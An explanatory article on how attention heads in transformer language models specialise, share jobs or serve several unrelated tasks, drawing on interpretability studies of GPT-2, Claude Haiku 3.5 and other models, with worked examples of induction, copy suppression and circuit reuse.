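# How attention heads specialise or are shared across tasks in transformer language models

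## What an attention head computes and how its job is identified

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Small units called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study because it is small, has 144 heads, and larger models have thousands.

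Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, want to identify what each attention head does. Some heads do one narrow job, some apply one general operation in many tasks, and some do several unrelated jobs. Several heads may also share the same job. These differences matter in practice because removing a head to stop one behaviour also damages whatever else that head does.

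### The parts of the model

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. Every layer reads these vectors, computes an update for each one and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream.

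Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then processes each position separately. The MLP block's hidden units are called MLP neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are numbers in the vector at each position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each position's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

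Since every part of the model only adds to the residual stream, the heads in a layer work independently, and the attention layer's output is the sum of their outputs. Researchers can therefore study each head's contribution separately.

### One head, written out

A head has four weight matrices. Two of them, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, turn the vector $x$ at each position into a shorter query and a shorter key. The head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of the query at the current position $i$ with the key at position $j$, which may be $i$ itself or any earlier one. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The other two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head carries over:

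$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

In practice, models also divide the scores by the square root of the query's dimension and rescale the vectors before they enter a head. Neither step matters for what follows.

The score equals $x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$, so the product $W_Q^{T}W_K$, called the QK circuit, alone determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it has attended. Elhage and colleagues show that the two can be separated with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear map from what it reads to what it writes.

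Both products are large matrices of low rank. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe GPT-2 Small as having 12 layers of 12 heads, with the model's width divided evenly among the heads of a layer. At a width of 768, each head has queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. Its OV matrix has 768 × 768 entries, almost 590,000, but $W_V$ reduces 768 numbers to 64 before $W_O$ expands them again, and $W_O$ cannot recover what $W_V$ dropped. The OV matrix therefore has rank at most 64, so everything the head can write is a combination of at most 64 independent directions. The QK matrix also has rank at most 64, because the score depends on the two positions only through a query and a key of 64 numbers each.

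### A worked example: previous-token and induction heads

When a text begins with a special start token followed by "Anna Lopez met Anna", a good guess at the next token is "Lopez". Two attention heads in successive layers can produce that guess.

Suppose the residual stream has nine slots at each position. The first three record the current token, in the order Anna, Lopez, met, so "Lopez" is (0, 1, 0). The next three will record the previous token, and the last three will record the prediction for the next token. Initially, the last six slots are zero, and for the start token all nine are zero.

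The earlier head is a previous-token head. Its QK circuit puts all the weight on the previous position, and its OV circuit copies the first three slots of that position into the middle three slots of the current one. The position of "Lopez" now also records that "Anna" came before it.

The later head is an induction head. It forms its query from the first three slots, which encode the current token, and its keys from the middle three, which encode the token before it, and doubles both. At the final "Anna" the query is (2, 0, 0), and the calculation is as follows.

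| Position | Token | Key | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 1 | Anna | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | Lopez | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | met | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Anna | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.017 |

The weight on "Lopez" is $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or 0.932. The OV circuit copies the identity of each attended token into the prediction slots in proportion to its weight. It writes (0.034, 0.932, 0.017), so the slot for "Lopez" gets by far the largest value.

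Without the previous-token head, every key would be zero, each position would get a weight of 0.2, and the induction head would write (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), which favours "Anna". So the induction head depends entirely on a head in an earlier layer that does not directly affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, because one head's output enters another head's keys. They found it in small models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, and a model with a single layer cannot have it. Real cases are less simple than this example, since two of the induction heads in the model they analysed also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that GPT-2 reaches the same result in a different way. There the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token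 and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, which lets the definition cover both routes. They feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that knowledge of language cannot help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The usual prefix-matching score is the average attention weight a head gives those tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports this score for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads. About 3% of the heads score 0.3 or more, and the highest reach 0.98. The random-token test misses some related heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025)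 describe heads that copy whole words by meaning. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

### Ablation, patching and attribution

Attention weights are easy to display but can mislead. For example, the attention pattern of the previous-token head above does not by itself show that the head serves induction. To find out what a head contributes, researchers intervene on it and observe how the model's output changes.

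Ablation, the simplest interference, replaces the head's output with something uninformative and measures the effect on the model's performance. Wang and colleagues used the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, because replacing it with zeros gave noisy results. Later parts of the model may rely on that average as a constant, which zeroing removes. A large effect shows that the model depends on the head, but not what the head passes on or where it sends it. A small effect doesn't prove that the head is unimportant, because other parts of the model can compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer and found that another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite that work for a figure of roughly 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in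 Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single heads and to ordinary training text, where the compensation is partial and noisy.

Patching is a narrower test, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a head's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that handle the language. Copying from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Restoring one head does nothing if the behaviour needs two heads together, and corrupting one does nothing if either of the two is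 enough. A refinement called path patching lets the change reach only one chosen later component, which separates a head's direct effects from those that pass through other heads.

A patching result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the inserted value may also clash with its new context. It recommends showing that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples, with patching of unrelated states as a control.

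Patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in one 70-billion-parameter model on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradient-based attribution, or attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward run. For an activation $a$, a replacement $a'$ and an output measure $M$, the estimate is

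$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M$$

This approximation treats the rest of the model as linear, but softmax is nonlinear. In the worked example, setting the key at "Lopez" to zero lowers the attention weight there by 0.73, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.25. If the matching score were 8 instead of 4, the true fall would be 0.80 and the predicted fall 0.01. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient can therefore miss the components that determine where the head attends. Kramár and colleagues found such misses in practice, along with others in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

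Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in attribution patching. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 18% of the full range of effects on a name-completion task in GPT-2, and 52% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution. A correction that uses second derivatives in several steps cut the GPT-2 error to 3% but left the Gemma error at 41%. Attribution is best used to draw up a shortlist for patching to check, and a head's absence from that shortlist is weak evidence that it does nothing.

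### Four ways to divide the work

A specialised head does one narrow job across all text. A general-purpose head applies one operation, such as copying whichever earlier item is relevant, in many tasks that appear different. A polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs in different contexts. Several heads can also share one job, either because they duplicate each other or because each does part of it.

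If ablating a head makes a model worse at completing names, the head takes part in that task, but the result doesn't show what the head does in the rest of the text. The head could handle only names, copy relevant items of every sort, or handle names in one context and line breaks in another. Ablating a head that shares the job with two others might also produce this result, though somewhat weakly.

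One example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues labelled a negative name mover. They were studying how the model completes sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. In "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", but this head lowered the correct name's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then examined the head on a large sample of web text. They found that when earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the token's logit, whether or not the token is a name. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely.

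To measure how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does and compared the model's predictions with those under a full ablation of the head. The mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. This makes the head one of the best-documented specialised heads, though almost a quarter of its effect remains unexplained. The mechanism also affects the results of ablating other parts of the model. When the part that copies a name too confidently is removed, the head has nothing left to suppress, and the missing suppression offsets some of the loss.

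In other cases, examining more kinds of text has broadened the description of a head. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-sequence test for induction and also match words between English, French and German. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing what a head does across many kinds of text, and found one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviours, only one of which earlier work had noticed. They also suspect that some jobs are spread over heads so that no single head can be understood alone, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

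Telling the arrangements apart therefore requires studying a broad sample of text and examining the circuits. A head performs one operation if the same QK and OV rule explains its behaviour in every context, and is polysemantic if each context needs its own rule. When a job is spread across several heads, researchers need to intervene on groups of them, because removing one head may have little effect.

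### Superposition

Superposition is often discussed alongside polysemantic units, but it is a different idea. It means storing more features (properties of the text that the model represents) than there are dimensions or units, in directions that overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active with strength 1, reading along the other two directions gives −0.5, and a neuron that sets negative values to zero removes the error. When two are active at once, each reads as only 0.5. The scheme works as long as features are rarely active together, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for very many directions that hardly overlap.

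*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in small networks built for the purpose and argues that it probably happens in real ones, because it would explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. A November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists it among the field's hypotheses.

Polysemanticity is the observation that a unit takes part in unrelated things, and superposition is one possible explanation. The two are easy to confuse for neurons because a neuron can write in only one direction, so later parts of the model need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues define that as superposition. The stricter definition used here requires the features to outnumber the neurons, because a layer can also spread a small number of features across its neurons in directions that don't overlap.

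The gap between polysemanticity and superposition is wider for heads. A head in GPT-2 Small can write in 64 independent directions, so it could do three unrelated jobs and write each result in its own direction, which would let later layers distinguish the jobs. Such a head would be polysemantic without any superposition. Luger and colleagues could not determine whether the head they found in Claude Haiku 3.5 works this way.

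## One head that does several unrelated jobs

One of the clearest polysemantic heads is in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks, trained on web text and Python code. Researchers found it in 2023 while studying how the model completes the documentation of Python functions. They call it head 1.4, meaning head 4 in layer 1, with both counted from zero.

### Two roles in the docstring circuit

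A docstring is a short text at the top of a Python function that explains what the function does. It often has one line for each argument, in the same order as the definition. Suppose the definition lists `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and each docstring line starts with `:param`. After the lines for `load` and `size`, the next `:param` should introduce `files`. The model predicts the next argument correctly about 75% of the time.

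It could do so by counting lines, or by ruling out the names that the docstring has already covered. The researchers added extra arguments to the definition so that neither shortcut would give the right answer. The model still chose the right name in 56% of cases, against 17% by chance. The remaining method is to take the last name in the docstring, `size`, find it in the definition and predict the name that follows it there. Patching showed how the heads carry this out:

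1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies `size` onto the comma after it.
2. Head 2.0 copies that information from the comma onto `files`, whose position now records that `size` came before it.
3. In the docstring, at the newest `:param`, head 1.4 attends to the name that followed the previous `:param`, which is `size`, and copies it to the current position.
4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this to find `files` in the definition and copy it to the output.

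Head 1.4 acts as a previous-token head in the definition and as an induction head in the docstring. The researchers call its first role "fuzzy" because it spreads its attention over the last few tokens. The evidence for both roles comes from changing one part of the prompt at a time. The head's output mattered at the comma when the researchers replaced the earlier argument names in the definition with random words, and at the last `:param` when they put random words in the docstring instead.

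The circuit explains only part of the behaviour. When the researchers disabled every head except the eight they had identified, the model chose the right name in 42% of cases, and restoring three more heads raised this to 58%.

To see what determines the head's role, they built short prompts of the form S A B C S after the start token, where A, B and C are different words and S is a repeated token. At the final S, an induction head would attend to A and a previous-token head would attend to C. With `param` as S, head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. With a comma as S, it attended to the final comma and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended to the start token, which usually means a head is inactive.

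The head's role depends on more than the current token. When S was a comma and the researchers replaced C with an equals sign, the head appeared to switch back to induction. They suggest this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token just before the comma is a value and the argument's name comes earlier.

### The same head in ordinary text and code

The docstring task covers a tiny part of the text the model processes. In a follow-up, researchers collected about 5 million rows of attention weights from head 1.4 on 5,000 prompts from the training data. Each row shows where the head attends from one position. They labelled a row only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. Attention to the previous few tokens was the most common pattern, followed by inactivity.

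Many rows fitted no label. About 87% of the rows for two kinds of line break in indented code were unlabelled. In many of these, the head attends from an indented new line to an earlier line with deeper indentation, a behaviour that the docstring task had not revealed.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these behaviours. For each behaviour, they wrote prompts that resembled code from the training data and had an obvious next token. At the position where the head showed the behaviour, they forced it to attend only to the start token.

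| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct predictions, before and after | Mean probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same intervention at other positions had little effect. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 80%, but the probability of the correct token fell by more than half, so the head affected the output even where the prediction stayed correct.

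These results show that the model relies on one head for three different kinds of prediction. Because the researchers designed the prompts to bring out these behaviours, the results don't show how often each one matters in ordinary text. The researchers also couldn't explain how the head's weights produce all three, though they suggested that sharing a head saves parameters.

### Line breaks, years and split words in Claude Haiku 3.5

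A head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger commercial model, similarly has three behaviours. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to add up their lengths to estimate how much room is left on a line. This head, which is in an early layer, helps by attending from each newline to the previous one, which lets the model work out how wide the lines are.

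Luger and colleagues then found the head's other two behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The head also attends from later parts of long words to earlier parts, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Most of the examples the researchers looked at showed one of the three behaviours.

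Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar activations inside a head, so three apparent behaviours might be one. To check this, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs it affected most. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The line breaks, years and split words formed separate clusters in all three sets.

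Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because it can mislead in two ways. Queries might form two clusters along a direction in which every key is zero. The dot product would ignore that direction, so the clusters wouldn't affect where the head attends. Two behaviours might also differ only in directions that PCA discards, so a single cloud of points doesn't prove that a head has one job.

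A stronger test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check that together they reproduce the original. The researchers propose this test but have not run it. They chose this head because its behaviours separated so cleanly, so we can infer little from it about how cleanly the behaviours of a typical polysemantic head separate.

One of the head's jobs, which involves years, has an unexplained limit. HeadVis can break an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the attended position. When the text contained a year, the main pair was the three-digit ending and the token "1", which suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had given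 any sign of this cut-off.

### How one set of weights can hold several jobs

A head has a single QK matrix and a single OV matrix, but each can be a sum of simpler parts. The attention score, for example, can take the form

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k} (a_k \cdot x_i)(b_k \cdot x_j)$$

where each term checks for one property of the current position, along $a_k$, and one property of the attended position, along $b_k$. A term contributes only when both properties are present. A term that links year endings to "1" therefore adds nothing when the current token is a newline.

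A simplified head whose queries and keys each have three numbers shows how one head can do unrelated jobs on the text "interpretability in 1776". The first number handles years, the second handles split words, and the third gives the head somewhere to attend when neither job applies. The key is (1, 0, 0) at "1", (0, 1, 0) at "interpret", (0, 0, 3) at the start token and (0, 0, 0) at every other token.

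| Current token | Query | Score at "1" | Score at "interpret" | Score at the start token | Where most of the attention goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ability | (0, 6, 1) | not yet in the text | 6 | 3 | "interpret", 0.95 |
| in | (0, 0, 1) | not yet in the text | 0 | 3 | start token, 0.87 |
| 776 | (6, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 | 3 | "1", 0.94 |

The OV circuit can then write "this is a year" along one direction and the beginning of the split word along another.

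The jobs still share one softmax, so they can compete for attention. If a token had the query (6, 6, 1), the head would put about 0.49 of its attention on each of "1" and "interpret" and do both jobs at half strength. Sharing a head therefore works best when the jobs arise at different tokens, as they do in Claude Haiku 3.5, where no token is both a three-digit year ending and a newline.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for such parts inside real heads. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of terms that each read along one direction and write along another. The reading directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions. The researchers then gave each term a setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and trained the settings to turn off as many terms as possible while keeping the model's predictions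 unchanged. On the name-completion task, a small share of the terms in the known name-copying heads nearly reproduced the original behaviour.

Ahmad and colleagues decompose a head's matrix into a sum of terms and conclude that a single head contains several overlapping subfunctions. However, they found these within narrow tasks, so the terms may be parts of one job rather than unrelated jobs. There are also many other ways to write the same matrix as a sum, and one job can use several terms. They could not interpret some of the directions.

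### A head that researchers only partly understand

The line-width head is unusually easy to interpret. Another head, in a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams, but the examples show no obvious rule. In one text, Luger and colleagues saw it attend from "Knicks" to the name of the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for.

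This suggested that the head attends to whatever does not belong. The researchers tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. A head that ignored where the cities were would do so in about 20%.

The head's weights show the same pattern. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for countries and cities, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, their similarity is −0.47, while the similarity for cities in other countries is close to zero. The QK circuit thus lowers the attention score for cities that belong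 to the country, which the researchers call same-set suppression.

Detecting a place that is the odd one out explains only part of what the head does. Some of the texts on which the head is most active don't mention places at all, and others mention only places from the same region. In one text, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

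The rest of that text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27. The later head was responding to a mismatch between countries, even though "a" is not a place name.

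It is hard to count a head's jobs by looking at the tokens it connects, because an example that seems unrelated can follow the same rule using information from an earlier head. The remaining examples may do the same, or they may belong to a second job. Luger and colleagues could not cleanly separate the mechanism from the rest of the head's behaviour.

### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 Small

Researchers found all these heads by looking for interesting cases. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small to estimate how common polysemantic heads are.

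A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers trained one for each layer. Its input was the attention-weighted values of all 12 heads joined end to end, before $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. Each feature is therefore a direction $d_i$ with 12 slices, one for each head. The length of a slice relative to the total indicates how much of feature $i$ comes from head $k$:

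$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If all heads contributed equally, each would score 0.083. For each head, one researcher took the ten features with the highest scores, looked at the texts that activated them most and judged whether they had something in common.

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.5% |
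| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues estimate from this that at least 90% of the heads do several tasks. They count every head outside the top row as polysemantic, including the eight with only one or two exceptions. Counting those eight as monosemantic lowers the estimate to about 85%.

The researchers checked one of their conclusions without using the autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. When they ablated each head in layer 10 in turn on prompts written for each task, removing head 10.2 harmed performance most on both tasks. This supports the method for that head, but they did not repeat the check across the other heads.

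The estimate depends heavily on what the annotator counted as related. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text and raise the logits of words that fit it. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be seen as having one job, tracking context. By contrast, the annotator counted head 8.1 as having one job, copying prepositions, even though its ten features concern different prepositions, such as "with", "for" and "from".

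Sparse autoencoders may also make a single operation look like many. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different predicted token. An annotator who knows about induction will group them, but a general operation that nobody has described yet could look like many unrelated features. Luger and colleagues are similarly concerned that these methods split an operation such as copying across many features because each feature can write in only one direction.

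Other limits make the estimate too low. A head's second job may not appear among only ten features, so the researchers regard the 14 single-job heads only as candidates. The scores also measure weights, not how often a feature is active. The inspection gives good reason to think that heads with several jobs are common in GPT-2 Small, but the 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job.

Larger models have too many heads for one person to inspect in this way. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The pages make it easier to browse examples, but someone still has to decide which examples belong together.

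### Counting by where heads attend

An automatic count needs no annotator but has its own problems. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels into 12 categories. These depend mainly on where the attended token is, for example one token back, 17 to 64 tokens back, or just after the last occurrence of the current token. The count excludes the roughly 60% of attention that goes to tokens that mostly absorb spare attention, such as the start token.

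By this measure, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head had only 23% of its remaining attention in its largest category. But when Oskin merged the 12 categories into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure. The result depends on how finely one divides the behaviours, as it did in the GPT-2 inspection.

The position of the token a head attends to is also a poor guide to the head's job. A head that attends to one kind of word wherever it occurs would spread its attention over several distance categories and look diffuse. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has three jobs but would look like a nearly pure previous-token head, because it attends one token back for both its year and split-word behaviours, and the census treats newlines as resting places. The census shows that most heads in Mistral-7B attend to tokens in many places, but it can't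 show how many jobs they do.

### A head with one main job

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is the best evidence that some heads do have one main job. It lowers the logits of predicted tokens that have already appeared, a behaviour called copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues argue that this is the head's main role across the whole training distribution, and they support the claim with tests on text and weights.

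They began with the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In a sample of these, they counted a case as copy suppression only if it met three conditions:

- A token from the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions before the head acted.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

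About 80% of the sample qualified. This is stronger evidence than a collection of typical examples because the researchers defined the rule precisely enough that cases could fail it.

The weights provide further evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of texts. To test the OV circuit, the researchers calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. To test the QK circuit, they used the direction that represents a prediction of each token as the query and compared it with the keys for the whole vocabulary. In 95.7% of cases, the predicted token's key scored highest. The inputs in both tests contain information about only one token, so they don't fully match what the head receives in real text.

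Earlier studies of narrow tasks had described this head in more than one way. It lowers the score of the correct name in the name-completion task, and in repeated sequences of random tokens it lowers the score of the token that induction would predict. Copy suppression explains both effects, because in each case other heads are predicting that an earlier token will appear again. Studying a head on isolated tasks can therefore make one job look like several, as well as miss some of the head's jobs.

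Copy suppression leaves part of the head's effect unexplained, and most of that part seems to come from what the head writes beyond lowering the logit of the attended token. McDougall and colleagues found that 95.2% of the head's effect survived when they restricted only where it could attend, compared with 81.1% when they restricted only what it could write. In the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, copy suppression preserved 88.1% of its effect.

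The inspection with sparse autoencoders also found copy-suppression features, which Kissane and colleagues traced to head 10.7. They suspect that their autoencoders for the later layers miss some features of heads like this one, so ten features may represent it poorly. The more detailed tests justify calling it a head with one main job, but they do not rule out a smaller second one. The researchers cannot yet predict when or how strongly the head will suppress a token, so they cannot tell whether the rest of its effect comes from a separate job or from details of copy suppression missing from their description.

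## One general operation used in many tasks

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small performs the same operation in different tasks, and the rest of the model determines which token it suppresses. Other heads may serve many tasks in a similar way. Their weights are fixed, but what they act on depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream.

### Induction that matches more than tokens

Luger and colleagues found induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that don't need an exact copy of the current token. They call this fuzzy induction. In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before.

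The researchers used HeadVis to find the features behind this. In the QK circuit, the main pair of features linked an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. In the OV circuit, a line-break feature at the attended position led the head to raise the prediction of a line break at the current position. An ordinary induction head copies in the same way. Only the QK circuit is fuzzy, because it matches sounds instead of tokens.

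Other heads match a word with its translation, its opposite or a related family term, such as "aunt" with "uncle". Some match by position, pairing the first item in one list with the first in another. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers tend to match more loosely. This makes sense because a head can match words by sound or meaning only after earlier layers have computed that information.

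These examples come from several heads with different matching rules, so they show that a type of operation recurs across tasks, not that one head performs it in all of them.

### The answer-selection head

A better candidate for a single general-purpose head is the answer-selection head. Researchers first studied it in multiple-choice questions and named it for attending to the correct option and copying its label. But Luger and colleagues found that none of the texts on which it is most active were multiple-choice questions.

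The head also contributes to a function that classifies sentiment and to a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copies content stored at the attended token. The QK circuit matches a feature marking some content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model is about to produce such content.

The features differ between contexts. For example, the multiple-choice feature at the current position never occurs together with the sentiment feature at the attended position. The head might therefore perform one operation or many operations that look alike.

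The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that produced similar keys. The features with the most similar keys also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. These features were almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the key weights mapped them to similar keys. The query weights likewise mapped the features at the current position to similar queries.

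Suppose, for example, that the vector (1, 0, 0) marks the correct option in a multiple-choice question, (0, 1, 0) marks the right sentiment label and (0, 0, 1) marks the next speaker in a dialogue. The vectors are at right angles, so other parts of the model can distinguish them. If the head's key is the sum of a vector's three numbers, every vector gives a key of 1, and the head treats them alike. A polysemantic head would instead distinguish the vectors and pair each one with its own query.

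The same analysis gave a different result for the line-width head, which performs three unrelated functions. The features closest to one of its year features were all about years.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, but they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every text. The description "copies whatever is relevant" could fit almost any example after the fact. A stronger test would need a definition of "relevant" that a new example could contradict.

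### One circuit for names and colours

If general-purpose heads exist, whole circuits might also be reusable. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. They were responding to the common criticism that a circuit found in one task explains only that task.

The first task was indirect object identification (IOI), a name-completion task from earlier research on GPT-2 Small. In one example, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, and the model should complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in all 1,000 examples.

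The second task, Colored Objects, describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Each prompt begins with a solved example. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

The researchers used path patching to trace each circuit backwards from the output. They found similar steps in both:

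| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "Robert" | Mostly the same heads detect the second "pencil" |
| Direct the copying | Inhibition heads steer later heads away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads bring information about "pencil" to the final position |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads attend to "Matthew" and raise its logit | Mostly the same mover heads attend to "blue" and raise its logit |
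| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 lowers the logit of "Robert" | Head 19.1 has little effect |

The main difference is in the second step, where the inhibition heads indicate what not to copy and the content gatherers what to copy. To check the role of the content gatherers, the researchers blocked their attention from the final position to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the accuracy of guessing randomly among three colours. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

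When the researchers took the most important 2% of heads at each step, they counted 32 heads across the two circuits, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit.

### Repairing the colour circuit

The inhibition heads were active in the Colored Objects task too, but they didn't help. They spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads do the same thing in both tasks, forcing them to concentrate on the wrong colours should improve the model's accuracy.

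They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They changed nothing else, and the later heads processed the new outputs as usual.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

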